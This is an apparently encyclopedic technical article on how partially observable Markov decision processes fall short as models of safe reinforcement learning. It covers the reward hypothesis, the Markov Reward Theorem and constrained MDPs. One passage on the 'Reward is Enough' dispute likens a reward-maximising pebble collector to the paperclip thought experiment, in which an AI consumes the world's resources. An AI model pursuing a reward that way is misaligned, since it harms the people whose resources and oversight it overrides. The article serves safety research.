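# Limitations of partially observable Markov decision processes as a model of safe reinforcement learning

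## What a POMDP is and what safe learning requires

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions in a world it cannot fully see. At each step, the agent picks an action, the state of the world changes partly at random, and the agent receives an observation that gives only partial evidence of the new state. The agent also receives a numerical reward, and it aims to maximize the expected total of these rewards. Engineers have applied the model to machine maintenance, robot navigation and aircraft collision avoidance, and researchers now use it to describe the training of language models that search the web and operate software.

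Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by acting and observing the rewards that follow. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is also important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints during learning, deployment or both. This definition adds requirements to the usual objective of maximising expected return, and how well a POMDP can represent them depends on its components.

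### States, actions and rewards

A POMDP builds on a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows the current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R$. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$. Both depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached $s$, and this is called the Markov property. A reward that has this property and is a single number at each step is a scalar Markov reward.

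A reward function $R(s,a)$ can still take past events into account, because whoever builds the model decides what goes into the state. Suppose a robot must not enter a certain room twice. If the state records only the robot's current location, no function $R(s,a)$ can penalise only the second visit. Adding one bit that records whether the robot has already been in the room makes the penalty easy to write. This technique, called state augmentation, can handle many safety requirements, but it makes the state space larger.

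Most versions also have a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The return of a single run is the discounted sum

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a loss fifty steps away counts about 8% as much as the same loss now. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the formula as the undiscounted total an agent would expect if the run had a probability $1-\gamma$ of ending at every step. Under either interpretation, harm far in the future counts for little unless $\gamma$ is very close to 1.

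### Hidden states and the belief

A POMDP keeps all of this and adds three elements: a set $O$ of possible observations; an observation function $Z$, where $Z(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$; and an initial belief $b_0$, a probability distribution over the starting state. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) write the whole model as the tuple $(S,A,O,T,R,Z,\gamma,b_0)$ in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

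The agent never sees $s_t$. What it has at step $t$ is its history, the sequence of actions and observations so far, $h_t = (a_0,o_0,\dots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1})$. A policy $\pi$, in its most general form, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. The standard objective scores each policy by its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; b_0, \pi\right].$$

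The expectation averages over the unknown starting state, the random transitions and observations, and any randomness in the policy. One policy ranks above another exactly when its $J$ is larger.

To act sensibly the agent has to turn its history into an estimate of where things stand. The belief $b$ is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. After each action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

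$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the predicted probability that the world has moved to a given state. Multiplying by $Z$ gives more weight to states that would make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Ho and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. A rover in a cave must choose between two tunnels, and tunnel A may have rocky ground that damages its wheels. The rover starts with a probability of 0.5 that A is rocky. Its sensor, which is right 80% of the time, reports rocks. Sensing does not change the ground, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 0.5. The weight for "rocky" is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and the weight for "clear" is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Dividing the "rocky" weight by the sum of the two gives an updated belief of $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ that A is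 rocky. A second, independent report of rocks would raise the belief to about 0.94, while a report of clear ground would return it to 0.5.

The rover's initial belief gives tunnel B zero probability of being rocky. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood of each sensor reading, so no number of readings can raise it. A state outside the belief support (the set of states with probability above zero) stays outside unless a transition leads into it. If the modeller was wrong and tunnel B is rocky, the rover will drive in with a belief that still rules out rocks.

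### Why the last observation is not enough

A robot that reacts only to its current observation must do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues use a toy problem to work out how much memory good behaviour can require. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and points to the correct door 85% of the time. With no information, opening a door has an expected value of $(10-100)/2 = -45$, so the agent should listen.

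After the agent hears the tiger once on the left, its belief that the tiger is there is 0.85, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. That is worse than the reward of $-1$ for listening again. Two matching reports raise the belief to about 0.97 and the expected reward for opening the door to roughly 6.7. The optimal long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The best action therefore depends on earlier sounds as well as the latest one. When listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead grows from two to five. There is no known limit, in terms of the size of the problem, on how much memory an optimal policy may need.

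The belief condenses all that memory into what Kaelbling and colleagues describe as a sufficient statistic: once the agent has the correct belief, the rest of its history adds nothing to what it knows about the current state. The belief can therefore serve as the state of a new, fully observable MDP. The actions stay the same, Bayes' rule gives the transitions, and the reward is the average $\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. An optimal policy for this belief MDP is optimal for the original POMDP. However, the belief MDP is much larger. Even for the tiger problem, which has two hidden states, it has infinitely many states, one for every number between 0 and 1.

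"Sufficient" here means sufficient for predicting states and maximising expected reward, but not for determining every quantity that a safety rule might mention. For example, two rovers can hold identical beliefs about the ground ahead when one has already used most of its allowance for wheel damage. If the state does not include past damage, their beliefs do not show this difference.

### Where the model came from, and who knows its numbers

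Karl Johan Åström (1965) set out the general framework in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and operations researchers developed it over the following years. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) worked through a machine-maintenance problem in which the controller sees the machine's output but not its inner condition, and gave an algorithm for any finite number of remaining steps. AI researchers took up the framework in the 1990s. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994) found the existing algorithms highly inefficient and offered a faster one. Their 1998 paper gave AI researchers a unified account of the subject.

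Researchers later applied POMDPs to safety-critical problems. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2010) generated avoidance logic from models of the aircraft, the sensors and the intruder, using an MDP where sensors locate the intruder precisely and a POMDP where they do not. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) name noisy sensors and the variability of pilots among the main difficulties for collision avoidance in commercial aviation.

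In all this work, somebody supplies the model. Kaelbling and colleagues describe their task as planning "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics and a reward structure". In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner does not know $T$ or $Z$, and usually finds out about $R$ only through the rewards it gets. It therefore cannot simply run the Bayes update above, which requires $T$ and $Z$. It has to work from the raw history or a learned summary of it.

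Research on language-model agents also uses POMDPs. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats older preference training as a degenerate one-step MDP, with one prompt, one response and one score. For agents that use tools over many steps, it uses a POMDP with expected discounted reward as the objective. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) has the same set-up, with a policy that depends on the entire interaction history. Anything the standard objective omits is therefore also omitted for these agents.

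### What safety-critical work demands

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common ways of writing a safety constraint and mentions several more. A policy can satisfy one of these constraints and badly fail another.

The least strict safety requirement is a limit on expected harm. The cave rover's operators might accept wheel damage as long as the average stays below that limit. Such a limit suits harm that accumulates and that someone can repair or pay for, such as wear or fuel use.

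An average is a poor guide to the worst runs, though. If one route always costs 12 and another costs 10 in 95% of runs and 50 in the rest, their expected costs are equal, but in the worst 5% of runs the second costs more than four times as much. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) gives a more realistic example, in which a rover crosses a map with obstacles in a quarter of the cells. The rover moves as intended with probability 0.7, and even from an adjacent cell it locates an obstacle correctly with probability only 0.6. Each ordinary cell costs 2 in fuel and each collision costs 10. The planner computes paths for the expected cost and for two measures that give extra weight to bad outcomes. One of these is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction of runs.

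Some limits allow no exceptions. In a chemical plant, for example, the controller may have to keep the temperature below a maximum throughout every run. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that a limit on expected cost gives only statistical safety, because it restricts the average over many episodes without prohibiting individual violations. Such plants need a constraint on each path.

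Safe learning also requires an agent to keep its options open. A rover that drives into a crater too steep to climb out of may have broken no rule and damaged nothing, but its mission is over. The crater is a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover good performance. Conventional learning algorithms rule out traps by assuming that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues cite 2012 work by Moldovan and Abbeel that dropped this assumption and instead required the agent to preserve a way back to its safe starting state. With a known model, expected return accounts for the rewards a stranded rover forgoes, but not for tasks its operators have yet to think of.

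A learner that ends up safe can still do harm during training. A robot arm learning on real hardware, for example, can break something on its first day. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite set of candidate models of the robot's dynamics and require the constraints to hold under all of them. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the learner stays safe throughout training with high probability, and they tested the method on real robots. Such guarantees are unusual when the constraint is a cap on expected total cost. Wachi and colleagues' table of representative work lists eighteen algorithms of that type that learn by interacting with the environment. Only one has a guarantee that covers training, five have one that applies after convergence, and twelve have none. By contrast, seven of eight algorithms for limits that must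 hold at every step have a guarantee that covers training.

Finally, harm may occur that no sensor reports. For example, a factory machine with a worn internal part may make faulty brake pads that nobody inspects. The formal model can represent this harm because $R(s,a)$ may depend on the hidden state, and a planner with the correct model can calculate the expected harm from its belief. A learner, however, has to receive the reward. The history $h_t$ contains only actions and observations, so it does not record a reward that nobody measures.

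### The commitments under strain

These demands involve different parts of the model. A POMDP has one reward, so a harm that the designer wants to cap, or to rule out regardless of the benefit, has to be measured on the same scale as everything else. The reward hypothesis is the claim that a single reward is enough for any goal. A POMDP also ranks policies by expected return, so two routes with the same mean rank equally even if their worst cases are very different. Finally, it takes its transition, observation and reward functions as given, but traps and unreported harm are most dangerous when those functions are unknown or wrong, as with tunnel B.

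The remaining commitment has more to do with how people use the model than with its equations. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most research treats learning as producing a finished artifact, typically a policy, which researchers then test separately. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) similarly criticizes the idea of converging to an optimal policy and deploying it indefinitely. If researchers score only the final policy, a learner that wrecked forty rovers during training does as well as one that reached the same policy without wrecking any.

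Bowling and Elelimy doubt that moving from MDPs to POMDPs would solve the problem, since the usual assumptions about the environment would carry over. They propose replacing the model with an arbitrary process over histories and dropping the distinction between training and testing, so that all past experience is training and all future experience is the test. They address continual learning rather than safety, and they keep a discounted sum of rewards as the agent's goal, so their proposal still uses a single reward and an expectation.

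We can also answer them within the POMDP. A policy that maps every history to an action can itself be a learning procedure. If the hidden state includes the unknown facts about the environment, and the initial belief spreads probability over their possible values, then $J(\pi)$ includes the penalty for every rover lost during learning. But the initial belief must give the real dangers a probability above zero, and because $J(\pi)$ is an average, enough reward can still offset the lost rovers.

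## Which goals a single reward can express

With the standard objective $J(\pi)$, a designer can tell an agent what to do only by choosing the reward function. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that this is always enough. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If the hypothesis is right, a designer can state any safety requirement by choosing the right rewards.

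The hypothesis is informal, though, and its truth depends on what it takes for a reward to express a goal.

### What it takes to express a goal

In the weakest sense, a reward expresses a goal if the policy the designer wants is optimal under that reward. In a fully observable MDP, such a reward is easy to construct for any stationary deterministic policy $\pi^*$, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give the agent a reward of +1 for taking the action $\pi^*(s)$ in state $s$ and −1 for taking any other. An agent that follows $\pi^*$ gets a discounted return of $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the highest possible.

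This reward is of little use for safety. To specify it, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which the agent is usually supposed to find out. The reward also penalizes every mistake equally. A rover that waits one step when it should have driven loses two points, and so does a rover that drives into a crater and follows $\pi^*$ from then on.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, count a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks all policies as the designer does. They use this stricter criterion because a learning algorithm seldom finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also correctly order the imperfect policies the algorithm might produce. Many rankings match no Markov reward. For example, suppose a designer has one reward for progress and another for safety, and ranks policies by whichever of the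 two expected returns is lower. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward gives this ranking unless the same return is the lower one for every policy. In general, a single reward can replace several only when a weighted sum of them would give the same ranking.

Whether a reward can express a goal also depends on how many environments it has to work in. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". They call this a modal task because it concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. In one known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and attach a penalty to entering them. In another environment the list is different, so the same reward no longer expresses the instruction. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove a related result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*: a goal may have a suitable reward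 in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will be in cannot get around this by choosing the reward values more carefully.

### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express in the ranking sense. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where $A \succsim B$ means distribution $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means the two are equally good. A policy and an environment produce one such distribution for each length of run. The designer prefers one policy to another if its distribution is preferred at every length from some point onwards. The preference between distributions does not depend on the environment, so a reward that captures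 it works in every environment.

Four of their five conditions, or axioms, come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

*Completeness* requires a preference to rank every pair, with $A$ better, $B$ better, or the two equally good. A mission team that cannot decide how many lost rock samples would be as bad as one injured technician does not have a complete preference. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) suggest in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that this condition may be too strong, because some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common scale. A reward function will still contain an exchange rate between such values, even if nobody thinks that rate is correct.

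*Transitivity* rules out cycles. If the team prefers the short route to the smooth one and the smooth route to the sunny one, it must prefer the short route to the sunny one.

*Independence* concerns mixtures. Write $pA+(1-p)C$ for a lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. Then $A \succsim B$ must hold exactly when

$$pA+(1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB+(1-p)C.$$

Suppose the team would rather spend tomorrow drilling than taking photographs, and then learns of a 30% chance that a dust storm will cancel everything. It should still plan to drill, since the storm would be the same under either plan. Bowling and colleagues support the axiom by pointing out that it implies the best way to continue from a given history does not depend on what might have happened in another. The axiom still excludes much that safety engineers ask for, including a cap on expected cost and most forms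 of risk aversion.

*Continuity* requires that if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some $p$ for which $pA+(1-p)C \sim B$. Suppose that in $A$ the rover comes back with a rare rock, in $B$ it comes back with nothing, and in $C$ it is lost. Some probability of loss must then make the trip for the rock exactly as good as coming back with nothing. A team that refuses even a tiny risk of losing the rover, whatever the rock, violates the axiom.

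The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is the one that Bowling and colleagues added. Write $t \cdot A$ for the distribution $A$ with one extra transition $t$ (an observation and an action) placed at the front. For every transition there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

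The formula is easiest to understand when $\gamma(t)=1$. Suppose a rover will have either a productive day or a wasted one, each with probability one half, and an hour-long systems check must precede one of the two. The team should be indifferent to which day the check precedes. When $\gamma(t)$ is less than 1, putting $t$ first multiplies the difference in value between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(t)$.

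In either case, past events can never reverse the ranking of possible futures. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier used a similar condition, which they call memorylessness, and Bowling and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent when $\gamma(t)$ is allowed to exceed 1. The previous section's rule against entering a room twice violates this condition. Entering the room is as good as staying out before the robot's first visit but much worse afterwards, and no multiplier can turn a difference of zero into a large one.

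### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function $u$, a reward function $r$ and a discount function $\gamma$ such that $u$ ranks distributions in the preferred order, the empty history has utility 0, and

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big)=\sum_i p_i\,u(h_i).$$

The left equation makes utility a discounted sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the current transition. The right equation makes the utility of a lottery the average of the utilities of its outcomes, so the preference is linear in probabilities. The reward is unique except for its unit of measurement. The team later published a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

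It helps to see how far the first four axioms get on their own. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that they guarantee a utility $u(h)$ for every complete history, with lotteries ranked by average utility. Anyone who has such a utility can split it into steps by paying, for each new transition, the amount by which it changes the total:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

These rewards add up to $u$ of the whole history, so maximising their expected sum satisfies the preference. But each reward depends on $h$, everything that has happened so far. If one visit to the forbidden room has utility 0 and two visits have utility −10, then the reward for entering is 0 the first time and −10 the second, although the transition is the same. An agent or a designer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

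The fifth axiom removes the dependence on $h$. Put a single history $h$ in place of $A$ and the empty history in place of $B$. Taking utilities on both sides, and using the fact that the empty history has utility 0, gives

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,u(t\cdot h)=\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,u(t)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,u(h).$$

Multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ and writing $r(t)$ for $u(t)$ produces the left-hand equation of the theorem.

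The preference also determines the discount. If doing $t$ twice has 1.9 times the utility of doing it once, then $\gamma(t)=0.9$. A standard POMDP adds the restriction that the discount is the same at every step, which the theorem does not require.

Bowling and colleagues also consider preferences held by a designer who observes more than the agent does. If the designer's histories record the hidden states and the actions, and the preferences over those histories satisfy the axioms, the theorem yields a reward that depends on the hidden state and the action, which is the form $R(s,a)$ used in a POMDP.

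### Two counterexamples

A year before this theorem, Abel and colleagues found small environments with clear goals that no Markov reward can express. They defined a goal as a set of acceptable policies, and required the reward to make all of these policies optimal and every other policy worse.

Their "steady state" example has two states. The designer accepts only the policy that takes action $a_2$ in the starting state and $a_1$ in the other. An agent that takes $a_2$ in the starting state never reaches the other state, so a policy that takes $a_2$ in both states behaves the same way and earns the same return. No reward can therefore rank the accepted policy above this one.

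Bowling and colleagues reply that such a goal ranks one policy above another even when both produce identical histories, which a preference about outcomes should not do. The reply is convincing as long as the model is right. But a plant operator cares how a controller would respond to an alarm that has zero probability in the model, because the model may be wrong. The operator can account for this by giving the alarm a probability above zero. Policies that respond differently to the alarm then produce different histories, and a reward can rank one above the other.

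The "entailment" example is harder to dismiss. Again there are two states and two actions, and the designer accepts the two policies that take a different action in each state. Picture a rover that makes two stops and carries two drills, either of which overheats if the rover uses it twice. The state records only which stop the rover has reached. Let $x_i$ be the reward for using drill $i$ at the first stop and $y_j$ the (discounted) reward for using drill $j$ at the second, and let $V_{ij}=x_i+y_j$ be the value of doing both. Then

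$$V_{12}+V_{21}=x_1+y_2+x_2+y_1=V_{11}+V_{22}.$$

If the two acceptable plans share the highest value, the two that overheat a drill must have that value as well. The goal violates temporal γ-indifference because the better drill to use next is always the one not just used, so changing the first choice reverses the preference for the second.

The problem in this example is that the state does not record which drill the rover used at the first stop. With one extra bit to record it, the designer can penalise a repeat directly. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) develops this kind of fix, and Bowling and colleagues accept that it answers the example.

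Goals that no single reward can express are common. In their 2021 experiments, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward under a looser standard, which requires only that every acceptable policy beat every unacceptable one. For example, suppose at least one of two safety interlocks must stay on. A reward of 1 for each active interlock gives a total of 2 if both are on, 1 if only one is on and 0 if neither is, which meets the looser standard. But it also pushes the agent towards keeping both on, which the designer may not have wanted.

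In the same paper, Abel and colleagues show that a designer who knows the environment can use a linear program to find a suitable reward, or establish that none exists, in a manageable amount of time. They tried it in a small grid with a goal square and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious, so an agent next to the fire aimed to the side and relied on slips to make progress. A learner with the computed reward quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that nearly but not exactly matched the acceptable ones.

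### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In the 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, to collect as many round pebbles as possible, an agent that earns +1 for each one might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. The four researchers held that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as cautious or adventurous attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as specialised solutions that do not usually generalise.

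Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse this last argument in *Scalar reward is not enough*. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method for lists also handles single rewards, but the reverse is not true. They also point out that weighted sums miss some reasonable compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on progress and safety in every run. Whatever the weights, one of the first two policies gets the highest weighted sum, though many people would choose the third. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two gives a better average than the third on both progress and safety, but each run still scores zero on one of them.

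However, the reward hypothesis can hold even when there are several objectives. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer's preferences satisfy the five axioms, a single reward captures them. The dispute about expressiveness is therefore about how the objectives trade off against each other, and on that question the mathematical results support Vamplew and colleagues. A single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as Silver and colleagues say, but Skalse and Abate's result shows that it can represent no others. Silver and colleagues' claim about attitudes to risk needs the same qualification, because a Markov reward on the original states cannot in general reproduce a curved function of the return.

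Vamplew and colleagues also make arguments that would hold even if a single reward could express every goal. Without separate scores for each objective, an agent has little information to help it adapt when its operators change their priorities, and it can explain a decision only by reporting that it maximised reward. They give the example of a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. A system that tracks animal safety, human safety and production separately can recognise that it has never had to trade these off before, and can call a human or shut down. They also note that the pebble collector closely resembles the thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that consumes the world's resources to make paperclips.

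Researchers have more recently moved from asking whether reward is enough to comparing it with other ways of writing goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat each formalism as a language, and ask what it can express and how easy it is to compute with. They list constrained, lexicographic and risk-sensitive objectives, as well as temporal logic formulas, as more expressive than Markov reward. Markov reward is easier to compute with, because an algorithm can work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it.

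Abel and Ho also report on two lines of work from 2025. Davidson and colleagues represent goals as small programs that produce rewards. Ávila Pires and colleagues add a running total to the agent's state, which allows goals such as keeping a return within a given range. In one place, Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 theorem by implying that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. The original proves only that some do, and an environment with one state and two actions has none.

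### What a larger state can repair

The drills and the forbidden room have the same remedy, which is to add the relevant history to the state. If a preference over finite runs satisfies the first four axioms, a designer can always put the whole history into the state, and the history-dependent reward $r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$ becomes Markov. This can make the state space very large, since three actions and two observations give $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, histories of ten steps. Many rules need much less memory than the full history, often just a bit or a counter.

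A POMDP suits this repair because its hidden state can include the extra memory. If the hidden state also includes the unknown facts about the environment, as in the previous section, $R$ can penalise entering a state that has no way back in that environment, so "stay able to return" becomes an ordinary reward. The designer still has to work out the dead ends for each candidate environment, but need not know which one is real.

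Some rules about the agent's own uncertainty also need the extra memory. Suppose a rover must decide once whether to send a report about a tunnel, and should send it only when it is fairly sure whether the tunnel is rocky or clear. A reward that depends only on the tunnel's condition and the rover's choice cannot express this rule. Sending would have to earn more than silence both when the tunnel is rocky and when it is clear, so it would also earn more on average when the rover considers the two equally likely. If the state includes the sensor readings, the reward can depend on how conclusive they were.

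More memory does not help when a preference is not linear in probabilities. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1, under an objective that subtracts a penalty for variance from the average total. If the penalty is large enough, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first number, which makes the total always 1. They attribute the difficulty to temporal γ-indifference and suggest augmenting the state. That does work for the optimal policy, because an agent that remembers the first number can follow the plan, and a suitable reward can make that plan optimal.

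Adding information to the state does not let a reward reproduce a ranking by mean total minus a variance penalty. Suppose the penalty is twice the variance. A certain total of 0 then scores 0, and a certain total of 2 scores 2. A fair coin toss between them has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −1 and ranks below both. Any objective that averages a score over runs ranks the coin toss between the two certain totals, whatever the state contains.

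Memory also doesn't allow a reward to express a discontinuous preference. If a team would refuse any probability of losing the rover, whatever the gain, no finite penalty for the loss can represent that preference, because under a finite penalty any gain would justify a small enough risk.

To tell these cases apart, a designer can ask whether each complete run, hidden states included, could be given a finite score so that the average score ranks all policies correctly. If so, the requirement lacks only memory, and a POMDP can express it once its state is large enough. If not, the designer should check for two problems. The preference is not linear in probabilities if a coin toss between two policies is ever ranked in a way that averaging their scores could not produce. It is discontinuous if some harm is so grave that even a minute chance of it outweighs every possible gain. Some requirements,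 such as a strict cap on expected cost, have both problems. Enlarging the hidden state solves neither, because $J(\pi)$ remains an average of finite numbers.

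## Limits on expected cost, and why a penalty does not replace them

A limit on expected harm is the least strict of the usual safety requirements, yet it already goes beyond what a single reward can express. The standard model for it is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the basic reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A CMDP keeps the reward for the task and adds a second number at each step, the cost $c(s,a)$, which measures harm or resource use. The designer also sets a limit $d$, and the problem becomes

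$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\middle|\,\pi\right]\le d.$$

A team that will tolerate an average of three units of wheel damage per mission sets $d=3$ and does not have to decide how many rock samples a unit of damage is worth. Each type of harm can have its own cost and limit. If a cost is never negative, a limit of zero forbids the harm, because the average can be zero only if the harm has probability zero.

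CMDPs assume that the agent sees the state. CPOMDPs, which drop this assumption, inherit everything below and add difficulties of their own.

### Visit frequencies

A policy's expected reward and expected cost depend only on how often it takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure records these frequencies, with later steps discounted:

$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a \mid \pi).$$

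The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that state and action, and adding the results, gives $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$. The same sum with costs gives $(1-\gamma)C(\pi)$.

A set of non-negative numbers $x(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the agent is in each state as often as it starts there or arrives there. Write $x(s)$ for the total frequency of state $s$ over all actions, and $b_0$ for the distribution of the starting state. Then every state must satisfy

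$$x(s)=(1-\gamma)\,b_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{u}\sum_{a}T(u,a,s)\,x(u,a),$$

where $u$ runs over the states from which the agent may arrive.

The designer can therefore look for the best $x$ instead of the best policy, by maximising $\sum x(s,a)R(s,a)$ subject to these equations and to $\sum x(s,a)c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)d$. The objective and constraints are linear in $x$, so this is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. The best policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)$ divided by the total frequency of $s$.

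Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the Reward Hypothesis*, draws on Altman's book to explain that the best policy under a cost limit needs no memory, because a policy that looks only at the current state can match the occupancy measure of any policy that uses the whole history. But it may have to act at random. Without the cost limit, the possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner. The cost limit cuts off part of this solid, and the best remaining point may lie on the cut, between the original corners. With $n$ limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states.

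### An example with two states

Szepesvári's example has a left state and a right state. The agent can stay on the left or move right, but it can't leave the right state. The agent could be a battery-powered rover, with shade on the left and sunlight on the right. Staying in the shade earns nothing and uses no charge. Moving into the sun earns 1 and uses one unit of charge. Staying in the sun earns 1 and adds one unit, which counts as a cost of −1. Expected net use of charge must not exceed 0. Szepesvári sets $\gamma=0$ to keep the arithmetic simple, so only the first step counts.

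Suppose the rover starts in the shade with probability 0.75, and let $q$ be the probability that it moves when it does. Then

$$J=0.75q+0.25, \qquad C=0.75q-0.25.$$

The cost limit requires $q\le 1/3$. Since $J$ rises with $q$, the best policy moves with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays, for an expected return of 0.5. A deterministic rover cannot always move, because the cost of 0.5 would break the limit, so it must never move, and its return is 0.25, half that of the randomised policy.

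Operators may still want to rule out random choices. Szepesvári notes that these are hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people will ask why the system did what it did. But even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits can be intractable. Eugene Feinberg showed this in 2000 with a reduction from the classic hard problem of deciding whether a round trip on a network of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. Give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it leaves its home town. If there are $N$ towns, a deterministic policy that returns home every $N$ steps has a return of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. Setting both a lower and an upper limit at this number forces the return to equal it, and among deterministic policies only a tour of all $N$ towns achieves that.

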